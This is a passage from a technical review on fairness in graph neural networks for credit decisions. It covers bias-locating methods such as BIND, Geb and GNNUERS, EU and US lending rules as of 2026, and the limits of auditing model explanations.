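| | 10% | 88.5 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Pokec-z | None | 63.2 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| | 1% | 63.5 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| | 10% | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Pokec-n | None | 58.5 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
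| | 1% | 60.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| | 10% | 58.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The training sets contained at most 1,000 people, so the 10% deletions removed at most 100. On the income data, these deletions narrowed the statistical parity gap by 11 points and lowered accuracy by 3 points. On the bail data, they did little to narrow the gap, which suggests that the gap there does not come from a few unusual cases. The 1% results on Pokec are weak evidence, because the original gaps varied by more than 2 points between runs in three of the four cases.

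A developer can use BIND's list to look for errors or a badly sampled region, but a person can also be on the list because of a correct record. If most of one group's defaults in the training data are real, deleting some of them narrows the gap by removing accurate data. The researchers also created the links in the income and bail data by comparing people's records, so one person's influence on another reflects how they built the graph.

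### Biased subgraphs and their repair

Single people and single edges may miss a pattern such as a tightly connected community. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diagnostic and Actionable Explanations for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, search for whole subgraphs behind the gap and then try to repair them. They score a subgraph $G'$ by

$$B(G') = M(G; \theta) - M(G \setminus G'; \theta'),$$

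where $M$ is the gap, $\theta$ is the original model and $\theta'$ is the model after training on the graph without $G'$. The higher the score, the more the gap shrinks.

Their method, Geb, uses an evolutionary algorithm:

1. The software picks random nodes and takes each one, with its neighbours, as a candidate subgraph.
2. It combines pairs of candidates, keeping the edges they share and a random selection of the others, and then adds or drops an edge at random.
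3. It scores each candidate on three goals: a large reduction in the gap, few edges per node, and a high AUC for the model trained without the subgraph.
4. Candidates that no other candidate beats on all three goals go into the next round.
5. After the last round, a second search starts from the biased subgraphs. It may add new edges and change node features, and it looks for replacements that reduce the gap.

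Training a new model for every candidate edit would take too long, so Geb updates the old model with one step of gradient descent, based on the nodes whose predictions the edit is likely to change.

The table shows results on basketball players and on two samples from Pokec. Each cell gives the AUC and then the statistical parity gap in percentage points. FairGCN, from Dai and Wang, gives no explanations. It trains a GCN so that an opposing network cannot predict a person's group from the node vectors.

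| Dataset | GCN | GCN after Geb's repairs | FairGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA players | 78.3 / 7.9 | 74.6 / 0.5 | 77.0 / 1.0 |
| Pokec-z | 77.2 / 9.9 | 71.4 / 0.3 | 76.7 / 0.9 |
| Pokec-n | 75.1 / 9.6 | 72.6 / 6.3 | 74.9 / 0.8 |

Geb nearly closed the gap on two datasets but lost 4 to 6 points of AUC. FairGCN brought the gap to 1 point or less on all three datasets and lost at most 1.3 points of AUC. A developer who only wants a smaller gap therefore has little reason to use Geb. In the same comparison, REFEREE reached a gap of 2.8 points and an AUC of 75.6 on the NBA data but ran out of memory on both Pokec samples.

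Geb also describes where the gap arises. The biased subgraphs mostly contained links between people of the same group, and the repairs mostly added links between groups. This fits how message passing turns same-group links into a sign of group membership. But when Wang, Zeng and colleagues replaced same-group links with cross-group links at random, fairness did not reliably improve. Fairness therefore depends on which links are changed, not just on how many links fall within groups.

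The measure of compactness, the ratio of edges to nodes, is a weak point. A triangle has three edges and three nodes, so its ratio is 1. A chain of 1,000 nodes has 999 edges and a ratio of 0.999, so it counts as more compact than the triangle, although it is far too large to understand at a glance.

### Closing a gap in recommendations

In a recommender system, the graph connects users with the films, songs or products they have chosen, and the GNN predicts which new links a user would want. Unfairness can mean that one group of users gets less useful suggestions than another. In *GNNUERS*, Medda, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) explain this gap by finding past choices whose deletion from the graph would close it.

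The method adapts CF-GNNExplainer's search for the smallest set of link deletions, but uses it to reduce the difference in utility between two groups instead of to change one node's label. The loss is the square of this difference plus a penalty for the number of deletions. The search never restores a deleted link.

The utility measure, NDCG, is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the list. If a user has one relevant film, the utility is $1/\log_2(1 + r)$, where $r$ is the film's position, so first place gives 1 and third place gives 0.5. If the relevant film comes first for every man and third for every woman, the gap between the groups is 0.5.

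GNNUERS tries to close this gap by lowering the better-served group's utility. Medda and colleagues found that raising one group's utility and lowering the other's could call for conflicting deletions, so they switched off the part of the gradient that comes from the worse-served group. GNNUERS then searches for the choices that give the better-served group its advantage. In the example, it would succeed if the men's film also fell to third place. The gap would be 0, but no woman would have a better list, and with equal numbers of men and women, average utility would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. That drop conflicts with the paper's own definition of an optimal explanation, which requires overall utility to stay about the same. The result may still help a developer see where an advantage comes from, but the deletions would be a poor remedy.

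The datasets cover films, groceries, music and insurance, and each has between 268 and 25,741 users. Users are grouped by age and, except in the grocery data, by gender. After the search, the team describes the deleted links by how active the user was, how popular the user's items were, and how close the user was to others in the same group, which is more useful than a long list of links. In the music data, for example, older users had listened to 658 artists on average and younger users to 428, so having more data on some users than others may be one source of a gap.

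The software chooses which links to delete by checking the recommendations against users' actual later choices. Medda and colleagues justify this by saying they aim to explain a gap measured on those same choices. But a search through up to a million links can also fit chance patterns in the data, especially in the insurance dataset, which has only 346 users. Testing the same deletions on choices the search did not use would show whether the pattern holds more widely.

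### Features that stand in for group membership

A feature such as a postcode can reveal a person's group to a model that never receives the group itself. To find such a feature, a developer first needs to know which features the model relies on across many cases. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) ranks features for each class that a GNN predicts.

GRAFT picks ten nodes of a class whose internal vectors in the model differ as much as possible. It computes integrated gradients for each node from a zero baseline and averages their absolute values. The features with the highest averages form the class profile, which a language model can turn into a short description. Because the values are absolute, the profile does not show whether a feature made the class more or less likely.

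To test GRAFT, Sahoo and Mishra planted a shortcut, an extra feature that was 1 for 95% of the nodes in one class and for 5% of all others, and trained a new model. In all 11 combinations of dataset and model, GRAFT ranked the planted feature among the top three for that class, and in nine it ranked the feature first. This is a fairly easy test. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting the most common features in each class would also find the planted one, although counting cannot confirm that the model uses it.

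The planted feature followed the class label, and the experiment involved no demographic groups. To find a stand-in for group membership, the developer must also check how strongly each highly ranked feature correlates with it. That requires data on people's groups, and checking features one by one can miss the problem. The bank account feature in the earlier example looks harmless on its own, but its average over a person's contacts predicts group membership much better, and the model uses such averages. GRAFT's published formula also covers only the node's own features, so the profile would be empty for the lender's model, which ignores the applicant's own features.

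The profiles also vary between training runs. For a GCN on one citation network, the top 20 features from two runs had an average overlap of 0.90, or about 19 shared features. For a GAT on another citation network, the overlap was 0.11, or about four. Some of this variation may be real, since two runs can produce models that rely on different words. A developer should therefore compute the profile for the model in use and not assume it will hold after retraining.

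### Whether an edge that widens the gap caused the unfairness

All the methods above except GRAFT rely on the inference that if removing something narrows the gap, it helped cause the gap. This can be correct as a claim about the model, because the deletion is an intervention. The further claim that "this edge caused the unfairness" needs more support.

A second applicant, $w$, belongs to the better-served group. The contacts of $w$ have repayment records of 1, 1 and 0, so $w$ scores 2/3 and gets a loan.

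| Edge deleted | Score of $v$ | Score of $w$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $v$ to $b$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| $w$ to a reliable contact | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Both deletions narrow the gap by the same amount, so by this test $w$'s link to a reliable person is as much a cause of the unfairness as the link between $v$ and $b$. But deleting the link between $v$ and $b$ gets $v$ a loan, while deleting $w$'s link only lowers $w$'s score. Reports of such results should give the change for each group as well as the change in the gap.

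A gap can also shrink because the model has lost information of every kind. If the lender deleted all the links, every applicant would get the same default score and the gap would vanish. Dai and Wang's results on Pokec-z are consistent with this: the network that ignored the links had a smaller gap than the GCN but was also less accurate. An edge set is therefore worth examining only if deleting it narrows the gap more than deleting the same number of random edges. The random replacements in the Geb experiments come closest to this check.

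REFEREE and GNNUERS keep the model's weights fixed, so their results describe how the current model uses an edge. BIND and Geb estimate what a model would learn without certain data. The two approaches can give different answers when a person's contacts and district both reveal group membership. Deleting the contacts narrows the gap in the current model, but a retrained model may rely on the district instead and restore the gap.

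Even a lasting reduction does not show that the edge was unfair. Suppose people who do business with $b$ default more often. The edge from $b$ to $v$ then carries accurate information, and it widens the gap if people in $v$'s group have more such contacts. Whether a lender may use that information is a legal and moral question that we cannot settle by deleting the edge.

As with counterfactual fairness, whether $v$'s group membership led to the refusal depends on why the edge exists. Perhaps $v$ would have had the same contact in either group. But if $v$ met $b$ because members of one group had to live in a poorer district, the edge passes on an earlier disadvantage, and the cause is housing rather than the link. Deleting the edge narrows the gap equally in both cases, so a deletion test can't distinguish them.

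### Whether explanations are equally good for every group

An explainer can work less well for one group than for another. Suppose a lender always names two contacts as the reason for a refusal. For $v$, naming $b$ and $c$ gives a Fid+ of 2/3. Another applicant has ten contacts, three with good records and seven with bad ones, and a score of 0.3. Without two of the bad contacts, the score rises to 3/8, which is still a refusal, and the Fid+ is only 0.075. This applicant would have to lose four bad contacts to get a loan, compared with one for $v$.

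If people in one group typically have more contacts, that group will get less informative explanations and advice that is harder to follow, even though the lender uses the same software for everyone. A developer would miss this by averaging fidelity over all applicants, but can check for it by computing fidelity and the number of necessary changes separately for each group.

Popoola and Sheppard found few checks of whether GNN explanations are fair across groups. They list three open questions: whether explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer work equally well for different groups, whether the explanations are equally faithful, and whether counterfactual explanations require equally difficult changes. Most evidence of unequal explanations comes from other kinds of models. Their survey cites work by Begley and colleagues that found lower explanation quality for demographic minorities,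 and work by Ustun and colleagues in which some groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, to reverse a credit or reoffending prediction.

The survey credits Agarwal and colleagues with finding that fairer GNNs give more stable explanations across groups. But their method, NIFTY, is designed to stabilize node vectors and predictions, so it offers little direct evidence about explanations.

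It is also unclear whether closing a gap in decisions makes explanations more equal. Popoola and Sheppard describe one method that improved both by training a model's internal vectors to be similar across groups. In an experiment with their own method, which used records of defendants rather than a graph, adding a fairness goal for the decisions alone increased the difference between the groups' explanations by 14%, while training for both goals reduced it by 24%. A developer who repairs the decisions therefore needs to test the explanations again.

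Checking explanation quality separately by sex and by ethnicity is not enough, because explanations can be equally good on average for women and men, and for two ethnic groups, yet poor for the women of one ethnic group. The survey describes this problem as largely unexplored for GNNs. Small subgroups make it hard to study, because an average over a handful of people varies a lot by chance. Fidelity scores also do not measure whether the people who receive explanations can understand and act on them, and the survey found no existing metric that compares this between groups.

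## What regulators ask for and what explanations can show them

Under European law, an explanation should now enable a refused applicant to understand the decision and challenge it. Fidelity scores do not measure whether it does. US law requires less detail from lenders. Regulators in both Europe and the US also want to know whether a lender treats groups differently, and explanations of individual refusals are much less useful for showing this.

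### European rules on credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats the uses of AI listed in its Annex III as high-risk. One entry is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except where the system detects financial fraud. This entry covers the model that refused $v$, but not a model that rates only companies or detects fraudsters on a payment service.

The obligations for these systems do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a 16-month delay for Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

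In the text adopted in 2024, four articles matter most for explanations and fairness checks:

- **Article 10** requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them.
- **Article 86** lets a person whom a decision seriously affects ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. It must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
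- **Article 74** gives market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and the training and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other ways of checking have proved insufficient.
- **Article 77** lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation. If that is not enough, they can ask for a technical test of the system.

Checking for bias by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for bias detection among the 2026 changes. The amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces the reference to Article 10(5) with a reference to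 a new Article 4a.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives applicants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, so they do not have to wait until 2027 for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

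According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm had to describe to her the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Providing the algorithm or describing every step is not enough, so a lender could not satisfy the ruling by sending $v$ the equations of message passing.

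Explaining a GNN's decision can reveal other people's data, a problem that does not arise when a model uses only the applicant's own. If the lender tells $v$ that without $b$ it would have approved the loan, it reveals that $b$ failed to repay. Under the ruling, a firm that believes an explanation contains protected data about other people, or trade secrets, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The most accurate explanation of a GNN's decision may therefore reach the regulator but not the applicant.

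### US rules on reasons and unequal effects

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, forbid lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or explain how to obtain them. Stating that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

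The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to be factors that the scoring system actually used, and it forbids leaving out a principal reason. The reasons must therefore be faithful to the model. "Low income" would be an unlawful reason for refusing $v$, because the model ignores income. But the commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that cites the repayment records of $v$'s business contacts might therefore be enough, even if it does not name $b$ and $c$ or explain what would have changed the decision.

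Until US rules changed in 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, which is liability for a practice that affects one group more harshly even if nobody intended it. Such a practice was lawful only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a less unequal practice. If the lender's contact rule approved 60% of one group and 40% of another, the lender might have had to justify it.

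The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed this test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April 2026. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. The lender's contact rule would now break Regulation B only if the lender deliberately used the contacts as a stand-in for group membership.

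The CFPB mainly argues that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics but does not mention effects, unlike the US statutes on employment and housing. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA with little discussion, and two more had assumed without deciding that such claims were possible.

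The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many critics argued that disparate impact matters especially for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that deliberate proxies remain unlawful and that disparate-impact liability could make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit.

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits challenge it. Two advocacy groups and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback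 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

Disparate impact still applies in parts of US lending law. The Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so it covers mortgages, and the CFPB acknowledges that some state laws impose it too. Whether a lender has to justify an unintended gap between groups now depends on the type of loan and the state.

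### A reason, a measurement and a proof

These laws lead to three different requests, which need different evidence.

| Request | Evidence that answers it | Answer for the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for the applicant | An explanation of one decision | The records of $b$ and $c$ |
| A measurement of the gap between groups | Decisions and data on group membership | Approval rates of 60% and 40% |
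| Proof of what the model relies on | Tests on the model itself, or its code | The mean of the contacts' records and nothing else |

A regulator can measure the gap between groups without an explanation. Suppose it has the decisions for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from each group, and the lender approved 600 in one group and 400 in the other. The statistical parity gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. The regulator can calculate this without access to the model or knowing that it is a GNN. The equal opportunity gap also requires data on who would have repaid, which an explainer cannot supply.

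Getting data on group membership is the harder problem. Regulation B limits the protected information that lenders may collect, and outside mortgages they generally may not ask about race. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also describes a rule of 1 May 2026 that removed the reasons for refusals and the detailed categories of race and ethnicity from the data lenders must report on small-business loans.

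Without such data, analysts often estimate group membership from surnames and addresses, and errors in these estimates hide part of the gap. Suppose the two groups are equally large, their approval rates are 60% and 40%, and the estimate is right for 80% of applicants in each, regardless of the decision. The applicants assigned to the better-served group then have an approval rate of $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 56\%$, and those assigned to the other group have a rate of 44%. The measured gap is 12 points, although the true gap is 20. Better explanations of the GNN would not correct this error.

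### The case for auditing through explanations

A regulator might still hope to check fairness by examining a lender's explanations, particularly if group data are missing. That argument has five premises:

1. The explanations are faithful to the model.
2. They reveal features or links that stand in for group membership.
3. They describe the model that makes the real decisions.
4. The auditor can verify them.
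5. What they reveal answers the legal question.

A regulator investigating a lender has good reason to doubt the lender's explanations of its model. The lender benefits from explanations that look fair, and Azzolin and colleagues showed that an accurate GNN can produce misleading ones. Their Extension Sufficiency Test detects many of these, but not all.

The regulator can reduce this problem by asking for claims that can be confirmed or refuted by rerunning the model. For example, it takes one run to check the claim "without $b$, the model would have granted the loan", whereas "the model relied mainly on $b$ and $c$" is open to interpretation. The lender also has to state whether it deleted the edge or only suppressed the message. A claim checked this way is reliable, but it covers only one change to one applicant's graph.

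The second premise fails if the stand-in looks harmless. The explanation for $v$ lists two people with bad repayment records, which most people would regard as ordinary credit information. It doesn't show that people in $v$'s group have more contacts with bad records. The regulator can find that out only by comparing contacts' records across groups, which requires the missing group data.

For the lender's model, that comparison also gives nothing new, because the model grants a loan exactly when the contacts' average record is at least 1/2. The share of each group that meets this condition therefore equals its approval rate. Explanations are more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs. For example, they can show that refusals depend mostly on contacts in one group and mostly on income in the other. The regulator then knows which inputs to test, but still needs the group data.

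On the third premise, a lender can explain the wrong model without intending to deceive. It may have retrained the model since the decision, or explained only the GNN in a hybrid whose final score comes from a table-based model. The graph also changes as people gain and lose contacts, so the same model may give $v$ a different score a month later, and an explanation computed on the new graph would not explain the old refusal.

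A lender can solve much of this by keeping each version of the model and a dated copy of the graph. An auditor can then rerun past decisions and compare the results with the letters that applicants received. If the model under audit disagrees with the deployed one on 1% of applicants, the chance that 300 randomly chosen reruns would all match is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the auditor would very probably notice. But the models' reasons could differ even when their decisions match, since two models can refuse the same person because of different contacts.

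### Why verifying explanations takes so much data

The fourth premise has the clearest theoretical result against it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who does not trust the provider and sees only a sample of its decisions and explanations. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their letters.

They treat an explanation of the decision on applicant $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$. The region $R_x$ is a set of similar cases, and $g_x$ is a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions within that region. For example, the lender might explain a refusal by stating that the model refuses people who earn between €20,000 and €25,000 and have changed jobs in the past year. If 100 applicants fit this description and the model approves seven of them, the rule is wrong for 7% of the region. This share is the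 local loss:

$$L(E, f, x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\big[\, g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x \,\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $E$ is the explainer and $\mu$ is the distribution of applicants. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$, such as 10%, and wants to know what share of applicants received an explanation with a local loss of at least $\gamma$.

The audit then works as follows:

1. Chance determines which $n$ applicants are in the sample. The auditor cannot choose or alter them.
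2. The provider supplies the model's decision and an explanation for each one.
3. The auditor uses only this material to estimate the share of bad explanations.

To check the explanation about income and job changes, the auditor needs other applicants who fit the description. The key quantity is therefore the locality $\lambda$, the share of the population that falls inside the smallest region. If a region covers one person in a million, a sample of 10,000 applicants contains on average 0.01 others from that region. The auditor will almost certainly have no one to check the explanation against, and so couldn't tell if the provider had made it up.

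Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, whatever procedure the auditor uses, there is a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if the sample size is no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon} \left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}.$$

The auditor accepts a small error in the tolerance $\gamma$ and another in the estimated share, and $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two. The terms $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. When the permitted errors are small, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The paper also gives a procedure that succeeds with a sample of about that size, so audits are feasible when the regions are large.

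In the worst case, combining weak evidence from many regions does not help, even though a few neighbours for each of thousands of explanations add up to a lot of data. The proof constructs models for which seeing fewer than a certain number of applicants from a region gives no information about whether the explanations are good.

Regions tend to shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose an explanation limits each of several independent features to a range that covers a third of the population. With two features, the region covers one person in nine. With ten, it covers one in 59,049, and with 20, about one in 3.5 billion.

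Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that this choice can be unavoidable even with simple data. In their example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any explanation that applies a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Gradient explanations implicitly apply such a rule.

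The result concerns the worst case, so some models are easier to audit. It does not cover explanations based on Shapley values, such as those of SubgraphX, because these do not come with a region. The theorem also assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, so that no two applicants are exactly alike.

The loan model does not meet that assumption, because its only inputs are records of 0 or 1. Anyone with one good contact and two bad ones is the same case as $v$, and an auditor with a large sample would find many such people. If the lender refused some and approved others, its explanation in terms of contacts would be incomplete.

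Most GNNs take far more detailed inputs. If an applicant has ten contacts and each contact has ten yes-or-no features, there are more than $10^{23}$ possible neighbourhoods, even ignoring the order of the contacts. Two applicants will almost never match exactly. The paper does not cover graphs, but the same shortage of comparable cases is likely to affect an audit of a GNN.

A successful audit also does not prove that the explanations show what the model's decisions are based on. A rule can predict those decisions correctly in its region and still mislead the applicant. For example, if everyone who earns between €20,000 and €25,000 in a certain town also has unreliable contacts, a rule about income would pass the audit even though the model never uses income.

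### What wider access changes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of applicants can never guarantee that a provider's explanations are trustworthy, and that the only option is an auditor with more access to the model. They do not settle which kinds of access would be enough.

An auditor who can choose inputs avoids the particular obstacle in their proof. The auditor can invent as many applicants inside a region as necessary, rather than wait for similar ones to turn up. About 385 random cases are enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. Checking 100 explanations this way would take 38,500 queries, a modest number for a computer.

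The invented cases must resemble real applicants because the local loss is an average over the people who apply. For a GNN, the auditor must also invent realistic contacts. The table compares three levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and explanations | Measure gaps if group data are available, and look for contradictions between similar cases | Whether an explanation is right when the sample contains no similar case |
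| Freely chosen queries | Delete contacts, change features and check claims about single decisions | Whether the model has a rule that no query triggered, or whether customers get the same model |
| The model, its code, the graph and the training data | Rerun past decisions, follow the exact computation and train alternative models | What the lender intended, and why people have the contacts they have |

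Articles 74 and 77 of the AI Act give authorities some of the access listed in the last row. An applicant has a right only to an explanation of the decision about them, which gives less access than the first row.

### An audit of the loan model

Suppose the lender falsely tells a regulator that it refused $v$ because of low income. If the regulator can submit altered graphs, it can change $v$'s income and leave everything else the same. The model still refuses $v$ at every income the regulator tries, so the lender's explanation is false for $v$ at those incomes.

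The regulator then deletes contacts. There are seven ways to keep at least one of the three, so it can try them all. The model grants the loan with $a$ alone, with $a$ and $b$, or with $a$ and $c$, and refuses in the other four cases. With seven queries, the regulator has confirmed what $v$ would want to know, that losing either $b$ or $c$ would have been enough for a loan.

But these queries do not establish the rule, because the results fit both the lender's real rule, which requires a mean of at least 1/2, and a rule that requires at least one good contact and at most one bad one.

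| Contacts' records | Mean of at least 1/2 | At least one good and at most one bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan | Loan |
| 0 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 1, 0 | Loan | Loan |
| 0, 0 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 1, 0, 0 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Loan | Refusal |

The first five rows cover every combination of $v$'s contacts. The two rules disagree only about applicants who have at least two bad contacts and at least as many good ones. The smallest such case has four contacts, one more than $v$ has, and the regulator has to think of trying it. Each query can rule out some rules, but others will always remain. If the model contained a special rule that affected one applicant in 10,000, 1,000 random queries would have less than a 10% chance of including anyone affected.

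Query access to a GNN can also be too limited to reveal the true explanation. Many lending systems would accept an applicant's details and look up the contacts internally. An auditor could then change $v$'s income but not delete $b$, and so could disprove the false explanation but not find the true one. If the lender provides a tool for removing contacts, the tool might suppress $b$'s message instead of deleting the edge. The score would then stay at 1/3, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that $b$ did not matter.

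With full access, the regulator can read in the code that the model takes the mean of the contacts' records and compares it with 1/2. An applicant with $g$ reliable contacts out of $n$ therefore gets a loan exactly when $2g \geq n$. This proves that income has no direct effect on any applicant's decision, including applicants no query has covered, so the regulator needs neither sampling nor the lender's explanation.

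The regulator can then run the rule on the stored graph, check that the results match the real decisions, and combine them with group data to measure the gap. It can also train a model that does not use contacts and compare the two. In Dai and Wang's experiments on Pokec, leaving out the links narrowed the gap but also lowered accuracy. Comparing the models shows the size of both changes, which a court needs to know when deciding whether a less unequal practice would serve the lender as well.

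Full access gives a complete answer here only because the model is so simple. The code of a real GNN describes its layers, but its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of learned weights, and nobody can read a rule from them. The regulator would have to go back to deleting edges and measuring the results. Unlike an outsider, it could choose the type of deletion, inspect the internal states and confirm that it had the right model. But it would usually have no proof of how the model behaves beyond the cases it tested.

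### Whether the finding answers the legal question

The problem with the fifth premise is that even a faithful and verified explanation may address the wrong question. Under the revised Regulation B, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if the lender used it intending to advantage or disadvantage a group. The finding that refusals depend on contacts' repayment records does not show why the lender chose to use those records.

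A regulator can still use an explanation to direct an investigation. If it shows that a model relies heavily on applicants' districts, the regulator can ask for the emails and test reports from when the lender added that feature. Evidence that the lender knew the districts closely matched ethnicity, and wanted that effect, would bear directly on intent. The CFPB declined to specify how much statistical evidence is enough to support a claim of intentional discrimination and left that to the courts.

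Explanations are more directly relevant where disparate impact still applies. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to identify the policy that causes a disparity, not just show an unequal outcome. Tests that trace a gap to the use of contacts' records can help them do that. Methods such as REFEREE and BIND look for the edges and training examples behind a gap, although their results have the weaknesses described in the previous section. EU equality law also forbids neutral practices that put people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage in access to services, unless the provider can justify them. Whether the lender's reasons justify the gap is a further question under both systems, and depends on how well the contacts' records predict repayment.

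Some cases depend on counterfactual fairness, meaning whether $v$ would have got the loan as a member of another group. Access to the model's code is not enough to determine this, because it does not show which contacts $v$ would then have had.

No regulator appears to have published an audit of a GNN that used explanations in this way, though an unpublished one may exist, since supervisors usually keep bank examinations confidential. Neither the CFPB's rule nor the ruling on Dun & Bradstreet deals specifically with GNNs. The AI Act's high-risk obligations for credit scoring do not begin until December 2027, so European authorities have had little occasion to use their new powers on a GNN.
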